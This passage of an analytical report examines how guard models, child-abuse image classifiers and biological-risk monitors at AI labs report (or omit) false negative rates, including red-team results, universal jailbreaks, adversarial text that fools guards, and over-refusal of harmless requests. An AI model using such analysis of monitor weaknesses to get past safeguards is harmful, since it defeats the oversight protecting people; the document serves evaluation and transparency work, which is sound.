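| Qwen Guard 4B (Alibaba) | 1 | 84.0% | 16.0% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B (Nvidia) | 2 | 77.3% | 22.8% | 31% |
| WildGuard 7B (Allen Institute for AI) | 3 | 73.8% | 26.2% | 33% |
| Granite Guardian 8B (IBM) | 5 | 68.8% | 31.2% | 25% |
| PoliteGuard 110M (Intel) | 9 | 58.7% | 41.3% | 54% |
| ShieldGemma 2B (Google) | 11 | 45.5% | 54.5% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B (Meta) | 12 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 11% |
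| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (OpenAI) | 13 | 24.9% | 75.1% | 7% |

(A chart in the paper implies about 21% for the last false positive rate, but that doesn't fit the precision and accuracy in its tables.)

Ranking by recall alone favors models that flag more text, whether or not it is harmful. The right-hand column shows that the top-ranked model flags nearly half of the harmless samples. PoliteGuard, a classifier for impolite language, ranks two places above ShieldGemma, although it flags harmless text almost as often as harmful text.

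*Omni-UBench* (2026) is a benchmark for guard models that handle several media. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small general model, scored 80.3 on safety but only 34.5 on utility, because it marked many harmless queries as harmful.

Qwen Guard's rank also depends on how the testers counted one of its labels. The model has three labels, "safe", "unsafe" and "controversial", and Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe. Had they counted it as safe, recall would have fallen from 84.0% to 46.8%, and the model would have dropped from first place to tenth. Its false positive rate would have fallen from 46% to about 7%. A team that downloads the model has to choose between these two operating points, and may not realize it.

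At that more lenient setting, Qwen Guard raises false alarms about as often as gpt-oss-safeguard on this data but still catches nearly twice as many true cases. This is a much fairer comparison than 84.0% against 24.9%.

### How the ranks change between test sets

About 73% of the unsafe samples and all the safe ones in the data come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text. Their reference labels come from Perspective API, an automated toxicity rater, and any score above 0.5 counts as unsafe. The score averages the ratings of a prompt and its continuation, but Harsh and colleagues tested the guards on prompts only, so some labels may reflect text that the guards were never given.

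The same classifier's false negative rate changes with the cut-off used to label test samples as unsafe. Qwen Guard misses 28.8% of unsafe samples at a cut-off of 0.3 and 7.7% at 0.7, because only the more blatant samples count as unsafe at the higher cut-off.

The three other datasets contain only unsafe material, such as harmful requests, and the ranks look quite different there.

| Recall on each dataset | RealToxicityPrompts | BeaverTails | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
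|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 80.1% | 94.8% | 100% | 54.5% |
| Nemotron Safety | 73.0% | 88.3% | 99.0% | 100% |
| EthicalEye | 71.5% | 30.8% | 6.8% | 23.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 22.0% | 63.1% | 92.2% | 92.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 20.2% | 36.3% | 80.6% | 83.1% |

Qwen Guard ranks first of the 14 on RealToxicityPrompts but eleventh on StrongREJECT. EthicalEye, a small toxicity classifier, ranks third on RealToxicityPrompts and thirteenth on HarmBench. These differences are hard to reconcile with Harsh and colleagues' description of the rankings as consistent across sources. The overall ranking mostly reflects performance on RealToxicityPrompts, since HarmBench and StrongREJECT together contribute only 257 samples.

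The results for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b differ even more between studies. *TRACE* tests guard models on prompts, on a model's reasoning and on its final answers. On prompts, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b has an F1 of 87.0%, sixth of 18 models. That F1 implies a false negative rate of at most 23%, compared with 75.1% in the study by Harsh and colleagues. The harmful prompts in *TRACE* are requests, often disguised by an attack technique, and the harmless ones come from real conversations with chatbots. A model whose policy concerns dangerous requests may reasonably pass a rude sentence from the web, so the two results don't contradict each other, but neither can be treated as the model's general false negative rate.

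*TRACE* is unusual in reporting false negative rates directly. PolyGuard-8B has the best balance on prompts, missing 9.6% of the unsafe ones and flagging 9.1% of the safe ones. YuFeng-XGuard-8B does best on reasoning, missing 13.7% of the unsafe examples and flagging 15.8% of the safe ones. Most models do worse on reasoning than on prompts, so a team that also screens its model's reasoning shouldn't reuse the false negative rate for prompts.

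The reference labels in *TRACE* come mostly from a majority vote of three language models, and they may be unreliable on the hardest prompts. One attack encodes a harmful request with a cipher. The two ShieldGemma models have identical F1 scores on these prompts, as they would if both flagged every prompt. If they did, their score implies that only about 31% of the encoded prompts are labelled unsafe, although all of them were built from harmful requests in the benchmark's source data. The labelling models may have failed to decode the rest, in which case a guard model that also failed to decode them would not have its misses counted as false negatives.

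Even two versions of one product can rank differently on different benchmarks. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that Llama Guard 2 missed more than its predecessor on ToxicChat (62.7% against 53.0%) but less on WildGuardTest (43.6% against 60.9%). Llama Guard 3 missed 50.0% on ToxicChat (with a false positive rate of 5.0%) but only 1.0% on a set of plainly harmful prompts, so a vendor could truthfully quote either miss rate.

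### Averages across datasets and domains

Evaluators often average over this variation. GuardBench, a public leaderboard, reports F1 on prompts in five languages and on English responses. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* announced that Granite Guardian models held six of the leaderboard's top ten places. The claim is fair, but a customer can't learn from it how often any of those models misses harmful content.

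Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* tests each model on 7,232 prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous. The headline score is the average F1 over the three sets, but the company also charts recall against the share of safe content that each model lets through. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, partnered with Nvidia, whose Nemotron models are among those tested, but states that it conducted the analysis independently.

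It needs that second chart because F1 depends on prevalence. A hypothetical classifier with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate would have an F1 of 0.86 on XSTest, where 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe, but 0.65 on ToxicChat, where about 7% are toxic. It would miss one in five unsafe or toxic prompts on both datasets. The average of the two scores describes neither dataset, let alone a customer's traffic.

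Results by domain are more useful to a team that knows what its product is for. For *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected more than 150 safety policies from eight domains and had language models write examples that break specific rules. They made a harmless version of each example with as few edits as possible, so that a guard can't succeed by spotting alarming words. (The benchmark is unrelated to the PolyGuard model above.) They tested 19 guards, using each guard's yes-or-no verdict.

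| Recall by domain | Social media messaging | Finance | Law | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| omni-moderation | 14.7% | 9.1% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 46.9% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrail | 27.9% | 53.0% | 33.1% | 37.4% | 79.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 54.8% | 60.6% | 65.8% | 29.0% | 75.9% |
| WildGuard | 85.1% | 77.1% | 63.8% | 50.3% | 86.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 81.6% | 86.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% | 90.0% |

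This is omni-moderation's recall at the flag, which OpenAI's sheet leaves out, though it is measured against policies other than OpenAI's. Recall for code is only 0.1%, but that domain covers things like insecure programming patterns, for which omni-moderation has no category. A team building a coding assistant would still miss 99.9% of these cases if it relied on the flag.

High recall can be misleading here, as elsewhere. Llama Guard 2 caught 86.6% of the unsafe legal examples, more than any other model in the table, but its F1 was 62.2%. A classifier that flags everything on a balanced test has an F1 of 66.7%, so Llama Guard 2 must have flagged most of the harmless counterparts too.

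Across all 19 guards, however, Kang and colleagues found the opposite tendency. On social media, average precision was 70.1% and average recall 47.9%, which they interpret as a bias toward misses over false alarms. A vendor may have commercial reasons to prefer misses, since customers notice blocked messages at once and may never learn about harmful ones that get through.

### The vendors' defence

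Vendors could reply that a classifier has no single false negative rate, because the rate depends on each customer's policy and traffic. The evidence above supports them. OpenAI leaves the policy for gpt-oss-safeguard entirely to the developer, and changing the policy changes which cases count as misses. Artificial Analysis had to write its own policy to test the model. A product page that listed a rate such as "12%" without the policy and traffic behind it would mislead many customers.

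But this is an argument against publishing one number without its conditions, and the figures that vendors already publish have the same problem. F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve also depend on the policy and the mix of cases, and unlike the false negative rate, they depend on prevalence too. A vendor that considers its F1 score on ToxicChat informative enough to publish can't object to publishing its recall on the same dataset.

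The defence is even weaker for omni-moderation, because OpenAI defined the categories and set the flags. Customers' traffic differs, but every customer who uses the flags gets the same thresholds.

Publishing false negative rates would require little new work. Calculating an F1 score already involves counting the misses. To calculate the area under the curve for omni-moderation, OpenAI needed scores for a set of labelled cases, and it could easily count how many of those the flag catches. OpenAI also tests the model on production data, which is closer to what customers send, but the areas in its sheet come only from a test set of public samples. A more realistic test doesn't necessarily produce a more informative number. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) evaluates a guardrail on real production traffic but reports F1 throughout.

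A vendor whose service has fixed categories could publish the recall and false positive rate of each category's flag, along with the number of true cases in the test data. It could report these figures separately for images and for the main languages, and include results at a few other thresholds. Keeping the thresholds secret protects little when the service returns both scores and flags, because anyone can estimate the thresholds by comparing the two.

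A vendor whose model takes the customer's policy as input could publish several sample policies in full, with the model's error rates under each. Artificial Analysis already publishes every prompt it used, so others can repeat its test or substitute their own wording. If the error rates varied widely between the sample policies, customers would have reason not to rely on a published rate for their own policy.

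Customers could then adapt the rates to their own traffic. Suppose a guard misses 5% of sexual content and 40% of threats. On a dating site where 80% of the true cases are sexual and 20% are threats, it would miss 12% overall. On a gaming forum with the opposite mix, it would miss 33%. The calculation is simple, but it requires the vendor to publish the rates by category.

It also assumes that users don't try to evade the guard. Kang and colleagues took unsafe examples that five leading guards had all caught and added text optimised to mislead the guards. Of the five, WildGuard then missed 19.8% of the examples on average, and the 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian missed 92.8%.

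## Classifiers that detect child sexual abuse images

In OpenAI's omni-moderation service, the category for sexual content involving minors covers only text. If a developer sends an image on its own, the service always returns a score of zero in that category, so the category's false negative rate for images is 100%. The broader "sexual" category does accept images. OpenAI tells developers never to send suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to omni-moderation. Since November 2026, it has offered approved organisations a separate, free image classifier for detecting CSAM.

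The classifier's model card, which describes how the model was built and how well it works, includes recall figures, one of which is alarmingly low. Press coverage of the launch featured two impressive percentages, but neither is a miss rate.

### Matching known images and classifying new ones

Platforms look for abuse images in two main ways. The first, hash matching, turns each upload into a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of images that experts have confirmed as abuse. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Build with child safety in mind*, this can identify a known image even after someone has resized or compressed it. The lists of fingerprints come from organisations that take reports of abuse images, including the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain.

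Hash matching misses any image that nobody has added to a list, which includes every new photograph of abuse and every newly generated AI image. Classifiers are meant to fill this gap by estimating from the picture itself how likely it is to show abuse.

*Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to build a classifier that detects child sexual abuse images. Some developers train it directly on confirmed abuse images. Others combine a nudity detector with a model that estimates age, so they don't have to train on material that is illegal to possess in most countries. The combined system tends to miss abuse images in which the child's face isn't visible or the nudity isn't explicit. It also misses an image if either model fails to recognise it. If each model recognises 90% of the relevant images and they fail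 independently, the combined system catches 81% and misses 19%.

A classifier trained on confirmed abuse images can pick up a broader range of signs. It probably performs worse on types of image that are scarce in the confirmed collection, but without published results by type of image, this is only a reasonable guess. François and colleagues add that a safety engineer choosing between products usually can't find out which of the two methods a vendor uses.

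### What fell by 48%

OpenAI estimated from images uploaded by users that its new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool and find roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The article adds that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. Business Standard also reports 48% fewer images requiring review. UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material*, which relays a report in The Hill, instead says the new tool falsely flags 48% fewer images.

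The 48% almost certainly refers to all flags, because only that reading fits well with the claim that abuse is twice as likely. A tool that finds the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags has 1/0.52, or 1.92, times the precision. If only the false flags had fallen by 48%, the improvement would depend on the old tool's precision. With an old precision of 37%, the new precision would be only 1.43 times as high. The factor comes close to two only if nearly all the old tool's flags were false, in which case the two readings are nearly the same.

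Suppose an old tool flags 1,000 images, of which 374 are abusive, and a new one flags 520 and also finds 374. The new tool is an improvement because reviewers have fewer images to check and fewer innocent users have their private pictures examined by a stranger. But the false negative rate of either tool can't be calculated from these counts, because they don't include the abusive images it missed.

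| Abusive images among all uploads | Found by each tool | Missed by each tool | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 374 | 26 | 6.5% |
| 600 | 374 | 226 | 37.7% |
| 1,000 | 374 | 626 | 62.6% |

OpenAI's claim is equally true in every row. The comparison gives the relative recall of the two tools, which is the recall of one divided by the recall of the other. Both recalls have the total number of abusive images in the denominator, so the total cancels out:

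relative recall = (374 / total) ÷ (374 / total) = 374 / 374 = 1.

This means relative recall takes little work to measure, since reviewers only have to look at what the tools flagged. It also means that two poor tools can score 1 as easily as two excellent ones.

A reader could convert relative recall into absolute recall if the old tool's recall were public. The press accounts don't name the old tool, but it may be a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, which OpenAI was running on uploads in September 2025. Confirming this wouldn't help much, because Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that other developers of these classifiers publish no model cards.

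A company that runs two tools over the same uploads can narrow the range without reviewing more images, by counting the abusive images that both tools found. If each tool found 374 and 350 of those were the same, there would be at least 398 abusive images altogether, and each tool would have missed at least 6% of them. If only 140 were the same, there would be at least 608, and each tool would have missed at least 38%. Ecologists estimate animal populations by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and catching again. The same method, which assumes that the two searches are independent, estimates the total number of abusive images as 374 × 374 divided by the overlap. That gives about 400 for an overlap of 350 and about 1,000 for an overlap of 140. Two classifiers probably find the same blatant images easiest, so this method would tend to underestimate both the total and the miss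 rate.

The direct method is to review a random sample of the images that neither tool flagged, but this is grim work. If a million uploads contained 1,000 abusive images and the new tool found 374, about one in 1,600 unflagged images would be a miss. Reviewers would have to look through roughly 48,000 private pictures to find 30 misses.

### The results from early partners

The 72% precision in the invented example is a real figure from a different test. Reviewers at fal, a company that hosts image-generating models, confirmed that 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags were new abuse images. El Observador gives the percentage without naming fal or saying that it covers only high-confidence flags, so it looks like the precision of all alerts, which is probably lower. The 72% also can't be combined with the 48% to describe the classifier, because the two numbers come from different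 images and possibly different thresholds.

Another early partner, the video company invideo AI, said one in four flagged cases led to a ban. This figure is even harder to interpret, because a ban depends on the company's rules as well as the image.

SafetyKit, which also tested the classifier early, measured something like recall. It found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children and missed 10%. The reliability of this figure depends on the number of cases and how SafetyKit found them. For example, 2 misses in 20 cases would give a 95% interval for the false negative rate of about 1% to 32%. If SafetyKit found the cases with another automated tool, that tool might have overlooked the same drawings as the classifier. A platform also can't infer much from this result about how often the classifier misses photographs.

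### The recall figures in the model card

OpenAI (2026) published the model card on 16 November, the day it released the classifier. It had trained and tested the classifier on access-controlled data from NCMEC's past cases. Because that data was already labelled, OpenAI could report absolute recall.

Rodriguez and colleagues highlight a gap of 23 to 29 percentage points in detection rates by race. The main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. Its false negative rate was therefore about 38.7% for images tagged as showing Black children and 9.7% to 15.5% for the other groups, which means it missed images in the first group two and a half to four times as often.

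Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, even if the sample was small. The smallest sample that fits 61.3% is 31 images, with 19 caught. The 95% interval for recall would then run from 42% to 78%, which is entirely below the lowest recall for any other group. With so few images, though, the size of the gap would be very uncertain.

An overall figure could easily have hidden the gap. If one abuse image in ten were tagged Black and the classifier caught 87% of the others, its overall recall would be 84%.

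Rodriguez and colleagues say the result means unequal protection if the test set is true to life, and there are reasons to doubt that it is. The racial tags are estimates, and the authors object that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance. More importantly, NCMEC's past cases are cases that somebody found and reported. Abuse images that no person or tool has ever recognised can't be among them, and those are probably the ones a classifier finds hardest. Recall on NCMEC's data may therefore be higher than recall on a platform's uploads. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) makes a related point about hotline statistics, which reflect how much abuse material organisations detect and report, and not how much exists. (ROOST is a nonprofit that builds open-source safety tools.)

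ROOST lists other limits that OpenAI acknowledges in the card. The classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children, OpenAI hasn't tested it on video, and its precision on real traffic can differ greatly from its precision on the test set, where abuse images are far more common.

Because the classifier returns a score, customers can raise its recall by lowering the threshold, and the 48% reduction in flags frees reviewers to check the additional images this would flag. In the invented example, a platform with enough reviewers for 1,000 flags could lower the new tool's threshold until it flagged 1,000 images, and use the 480 extra reviews to look for some of the abusive images it had been missing. OpenAI's headline comparison shows how many fewer reviews are needed to find roughly the same number of abusive images. A child-safety team would be at least as interested in how many more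 abusive images it could find with the same number of reviews.

### Model cards and closed evaluation servers

Possessing a test set of abuse images would be a crime in most places, so researchers can't download one to test a classifier, as they can with harmful text and an open guard model. Outsiders therefore depend on what developers disclose, which was very little until November 2026. ROOST calls OpenAI's model card the first for any classifier of child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

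François and colleagues had argued for such cards in April 2026. They think vendors publish nothing partly because of the market. Developers of general AI models compete for users, who read documentation to choose between similar models. The researchers count fewer than five classifiers for new abuse images on sale, and nearly all the outside classifiers that platforms disclose using are Thorn's Safer or Google's Content Safety API. With few sellers, few buyers and high switching costs, no vendor loses much business by not publishing.

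François and colleagues write that teams that don't know a tool's error rates set the wrong thresholds and put human reviewers in the wrong places, and that some abandon the tool. A team that knows its classifier is weak on a certain kind of image can send more of those images to human reviewers. The researchers want developers to report detection and error rates separately for photographs and AI-generated images, and by skin tone, gender, age and region.

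François and colleagues also blame the lack of technical transparency for halting a number of child-safety programmes in the EU. The EU's temporary rules on voluntary scanning, Regulation 2021/1232, made an exception to privacy law so that messaging services could look for abuse material, but required providers to publish yearly reports that included the number and ratio of false positives. The regulation doesn't mention false negatives by name, which reflects the worry behind the rules that scanning would expose innocent people's messages. The Digital Services Act has a separate duty to report moderation errors. To decide whether the intrusion was worthwhile, lawmakers would also need to know how much abuse the scanning found and missed. A 2024 amendment extended the rules to 3 April 2026, the day after François and colleagues published their article.

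They propose a closed evaluation server to get round the ban on possession. A trusted body such as NCMEC or the Internet Watch Foundation would keep a curated set of verified images on a secure machine. Developers would submit their classifiers to be run on the server and receive error rates in a standard format, broken down by type of content, demographic group and origin. They would never see the images. Medical researchers already use a similar arrangement for confidential patient data.

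A server like this would give every classifier the same test, so a figure such as 61.3% could be compared with other classifiers' results. The article leaves some details open, which the operator would have to settle. The operator would need to limit how often a developer can submit, or developers could adjust a classifier until it did well on that particular set. It would also need to report recall at several thresholds, alongside the false positive rate on ordinary pictures. A set of verified images would still contain only abuse that someone had already found.

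### Objections to publishing

Some people in the field fear that publishing a classifier's weaknesses helps offenders evade it. François and colleagues respond by citing the consensus in computer security that secrecy alone is poor protection, because attackers find weaknesses anyway. On this view, defenders should build several layers of protection so that a gap in one doesn't defeat the whole system.

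The comparison with computer security is imperfect. An attacker can often probe a program in private at no risk, but someone who tests an abuse-image classifier by uploading abuse images commits a crime and may be reported for it. OpenAI also restricts its classifier to vetted organisations. Secrecy may therefore protect these tools better than it protects ordinary software, but that is still a weak reason to withhold the figures that François and colleagues ask for. A recall of 61.3% for one group shows a platform that it has a serious problem without showing an offender how to disguise a picture. A detailed description of the images that the classifier misses would be more dangerous, but a developer can leave it out of a public card and share it with vetted customers.

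The other objection is that no shared benchmark exists, so any number a developer publishes will be imperfect and hard to compare. François and colleagues accept this but describe a "tragedy of first movers", in which each developer waits for the others and nobody publishes. They want developers to report whatever tests they have run and state the limitations. Rodriguez and colleagues, who include three of the same authors, add that companies fear criticism and legal liability.

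OpenAI's experience shows why the fear is reasonable. It is now the only developer with a published racial gap, while its competitors may have smaller or larger gaps, or may not know whether they have one. Rodriguez and colleagues try to reduce the penalty by giving OpenAI credit for the disclosure and expecting every provider to investigate the same problem. Some of the praise comes from interested parties, since François is ROOST's founding president and ROOST built the classifier into Coop, its free review tool, at launch. But Rodriguez and colleagues centre their article on the card's least flattering figure.

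In the card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarking of these tools. ROOST has begun a study of their accuracy, led by Rebecca Portnoff.

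## Biological-risk classifiers at AI laboratories

The false negative rate of a biological-risk classifier is hard to estimate, even for the company that built it. Questions about growing a virus, unlike abuse images, are legal to write and collect, but few people can judge whether a chatbot's answer would help someone make a weapon. OpenAI has published recall figures for some of its monitors, while Anthropic's best-known figures measure how often attacks succeed.

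### Where the true cases come from

Real requests for serious help with a biological weapon are extremely rare. If they occurred in one conversation in a million (an invented rate), a company would have to review about 300 million conversations to find 300 of them. If the classifier missed none of those 300, that would bound its miss rate at 1%. Test teams therefore use other kinds of examples. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the test set for that model's monitors combined borderline or plausibly dangerous conversations from real traffic, cases that the company's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour not yet seen in production.

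Experts then have to decide which cases the monitor should flag. Much of biology is dual-use, meaning the same work can serve medicine or weapons. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks. The accompanying policy sorts sensitive biology into three groups. Weaponization covers work with almost no legitimate use. High-risk dual use covers help that would meaningfully advance the design, growth or spread of a self-replicating biological agent, even if the user wants to make a vaccine. Low-risk dual use covers general explanations. The monitor should flag the first two groups and pass the rest.

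OpenAI acknowledges that experts don't fully agree on where dual-use research becomes too risky. A false negative in a borderline case may be a dangerous answer that the monitor failed to flag, or it may only mean that the labeller was stricter than the monitor.

### Two stages in a row

ChatGPT agent's monitoring has two stages. A fast topic filter checks whether text concerns biology and, if so, passes it to a slower reasoning monitor. The monitor classifies the text by the part of the policy it falls under, and the system blocks it if necessary. The table lists the figures OpenAI has published for this system and later ones.

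| Product and date of card | What OpenAI tested | Recall | Precision | True cases in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Topic filter | 96.0% | 73.7% | Not given |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Reasoning monitor, on hard cases | 83.8% | 64.7% | Not given |
| Images 2.0, April 2026 | Image monitor | "Comparable" to text | "Comparable" to text | 772 |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Both stages, on prompts | 87.7% | Not given | Not given |
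| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Both stages, on responses | 89.7% | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Both stages, overall | 94.8% | Not given | Not given |
| Images 2.5, September 2026 | Image monitor | "Comparable" to text | "Comparable" to text | Not given |

In OpenAI's image generator, either layer could block a picture, so a forbidden image got out only if both layers missed it. ChatGPT agent's system blocks a harmful text only if both stages flag it. If their errors are independent, the recalls multiply:

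0.960 × 0.838 = 0.804.

The two stages together would catch 80.4% of true cases and miss 19.6%.

Independence matters little here because the topic filter misses so few cases. The combined recall could range from 79.8% (0.960 + 0.838 − 1), if the filter dropped only cases that the monitor would have caught, to 83.8%, if it dropped only cases that the monitor would have missed.

The two recalls may not belong in the same calculation. OpenAI tested the topic filter on text that resembled ordinary traffic, with synthetic labels of "biological" or "non-biological". The filter's 96.0% recall therefore applies to biology in general, most of which is presumably harmless. If the filter caught only 85% of dangerous biology, the combined recall would fall to 71%. OpenAI also set the filter's threshold to reach at least 95% recall, so the 96.0% is partly a design choice.

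OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on a much harder set of examples, which biology experts labelled by hand. Some were successful jailbreaks (attempts to get forbidden help out of a model) that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, and others were on the border between high-risk and low-risk dual use. The monitor probably catches more than 83.8% of plainly dangerous requests. It could catch a smaller share of new kinds of attack, especially if OpenAI improved it using the jailbreaks that the earlier version missed.

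About a quarter of what the topic filter passes on isn't biology, but these errors only waste computing time. About a third of the reasoning monitor's flags on the hard set were wrong, and a wrong flag can block a legitimate researcher.

### The 772 images

A bioweapons expert found that a few pictures from Images 2.0, such as infographics, were accurate enough that they might help a novice with a harmful task. OpenAI therefore had its safety reasoning model check every input and output against a biological policy written for images. OpenAI tested this monitor on 772 images "that fell into this risk category" and reported recall and precision comparable to those of its live text systems.

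With 772 true cases, OpenAI could have published a fairly precise recall figure. At 83.8%, the recall of the July 2025 text monitor, the 95% interval would have been about 81% to 86%. The word "comparable" leaves the number of missed images unclear. The image monitor would have missed about 125 at 83.8% recall, but only about 40 if the live text systems had already reached the 94.8% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 in July and the image monitor matched them.

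The precision claim is even harder to interpret. Any classifier that flags something has a precision of 100% on a set that contains only true cases. To get a meaningful figure, OpenAI must also have used harmless images, but it doesn't mention any in the card. The number and difficulty of those images would affect the result.

OpenAI repeated the claim for Images 2.5 but did not give the size of the test set. Neither of the new image models reached the company's threshold for high biological capability, so OpenAI describes the safeguard as a precaution.

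### Checking both the prompt and the response

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI kept the two stages but used several topic filters in the first. In the model's two larger versions, some of these filters read the model's internal activity. Text goes to the reasoning monitor if any filter flags it, so adding a filter can raise the first stage's recall, but the system catches the extra cases only if the reasoning monitor flags them too.

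OpenAI doesn't define its "overall" recall of 94.8%. It presumably counts a case as caught if the system flags either the prompt or the response, since the figure is higher than the recall for either one and so can't be their average. In that case, if the two checks' errors were independent, both would miss 1.3% of cases (12.3% × 10.3%), but they missed 5.2%, four times as many.

On this reading, and if all three figures come from the same conversations, the prompt check catches 88% of all cases but only about half of those the response check misses. This overlap in misses is unsurprising because the same filters and monitor examine both texts. The overlap is much greater in cybersecurity, where checking responses alone gave a recall of 79.8% and adding the prompt check raised it only to 80.6%.

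OpenAI also reports 93.5% recall on key prompts that expert testers wrote while attempting six new tasks that stand in for more advanced biological threats. Neither this figure nor the 94.8% comes with a precision or false positive rate, so neither is enough to establish an operating point.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an outside test that included harmless requests as well. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested two models with their safeguards on. The system with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 99% of the harmless ones. The system with Astra refused 82.9% and allowed 95.3%, so it let through about half as many of the unwanted requests but refused nearly five times as many harmless ones.

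The 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol looks hard to reconcile with OpenAI's recall of 94.8%. SecureBio measured the full safety stack, including the main model's refusals, and the full stack should catch at least as much as the monitors alone. The gap may partly reflect SecureBio's choice of cases and its own definition of unacceptable help. SecureBio also noted that the answers it did not count as refusals varied considerably in risk. The configuration it tested may also have differed from the one OpenAI tested. Still, a reader who had seen only the 94.8% would probably have expected a much better result.

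### Fixed tests and expert attacks

A false negative rate on a fixed test set measures the share of known cases of a given kind that the classifier misses, while expert adversarial testing shows how much skill, time and access a determined person needs to get something past it. The testers change their approach after each failure, so their results don't come from a fixed population of cases.

The choice of prompts can greatly change a model's score on refusal tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, with the separate classifiers off, responded safely to 94.3% of severe biological prompts in the company's regular refusal test. It refused only 10.3% of another set of severe prompts, which attacker models had written to break earlier GPT models. That set was designed to produce low scores, though Astra scored 98.2% on it. When the main model resists so few attacks, the classifiers have to stop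 nearly all the rest, and their miss rate on ordinary harmful requests doesn't show whether they can.

Before launching ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had 16 testers with relevant PhDs attack it. They submitted 179 sets of conversations, and 16 of these exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. That 9% share is not a miss rate, because the testers chose what to submit and the total leaves out their failed attempts. For each of those 16 submissions, OpenAI says it either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content.

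The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. Over four rounds, it found seven that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched them all. The results show that skilled testers with unusual access could defeat those versions, but not how likely the next attacker is to succeed.

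Universal jailbreaks matter so much because they could let an attacker avoid OpenAI's account reviewers. OpenAI assumes that an attacker would need to question the model persistently for weeks or months, and that the reviewers would notice. Suppose the attacker needs ten forbidden answers, and each attempt has an independent 19.6% chance of getting through. The system would flag about 41 attempts before the attacker had all ten. At a miss rate of 5.2%, it would flag about 182, giving reviewers many more chances to ban the account. A universal jailbreak could get all ten answers through without a single flag, so the fixed-set miss rate is almost no help in measuring that danger.

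Anthropic's published work puts more weight on attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes input and output classifiers trained on synthetic examples, which were generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. Testers spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours on an early version without finding a universal jailbreak that drew detailed answers to most of the target questions, but that version also refused far too many harmless requests.

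Anthropic tested a later version of its classifiers with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts, which succeeded 86% of the time against the unguarded model and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers on. The 4.4% is the failure rate of the model and classifiers together. If every attack that beat the guarded model would also have beaten the unguarded one, the classifiers missed 4.4/86, or about 5%, of the attacks they needed to stop. The classifiers increased refusals in ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

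Anthropic then invited the public to try to make the later version answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Within about a week, four of the 339 participants had succeeded on all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. This result is compatible with a miss rate of about 5%, because 339 people trying for days can find the attacks that the classifiers miss. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the successor to that version, which also uses two stages. Classifiers that need little compute screen all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to classifiers that need more. Anthropic reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic and more than 1,700 hours of attacks by testers. The first figure measures how often ordinary users are refused and the second measures the testers' effort, so neither is a false negative rate.

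### What secrecy protects

The case for secrecy is stronger in biology than in most other areas. A company can patch a classifier, but it can't take back instructions that someone has already copied, and a single successful attack could do enormous harm. The exact policy wording would help an attacker, and so might recall broken down by topic, because it would show where the classifier is weakest. OpenAI keeps such details in an internal report, which its Safety Advisory Group relied on when it recommended releasing GPT-5.6. OpenAI also withholds some threat scenarios because they could be hazardous.

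As with abuse images, an overall recall figure helps an attacker far less than a description of the misses would. An attacker who learns that a monitor missed 16.2% of an old test set doesn't learn which cases it missed. The figure might encourage some people to keep trying, but OpenAI evidently considered that risk acceptable, since it published recall for ChatGPT agent and again for GPT-5.6. This makes the missing figures for the image monitors difficult to defend on security grounds. Publishing the number of test cases and the false positive rate on harmless biology questions would be even safer.

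Readers can't check OpenAI's most important conclusion, that the safeguards for each of these text models "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI gives a minimum recall of 95% for the topic filter but none for the reasoning monitor. Readers therefore can't tell whether the monitor's 83.8% was comfortably adequate or barely acceptable, or whether a lower figure would have delayed the launch.

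### Disclosure to an independent evaluator

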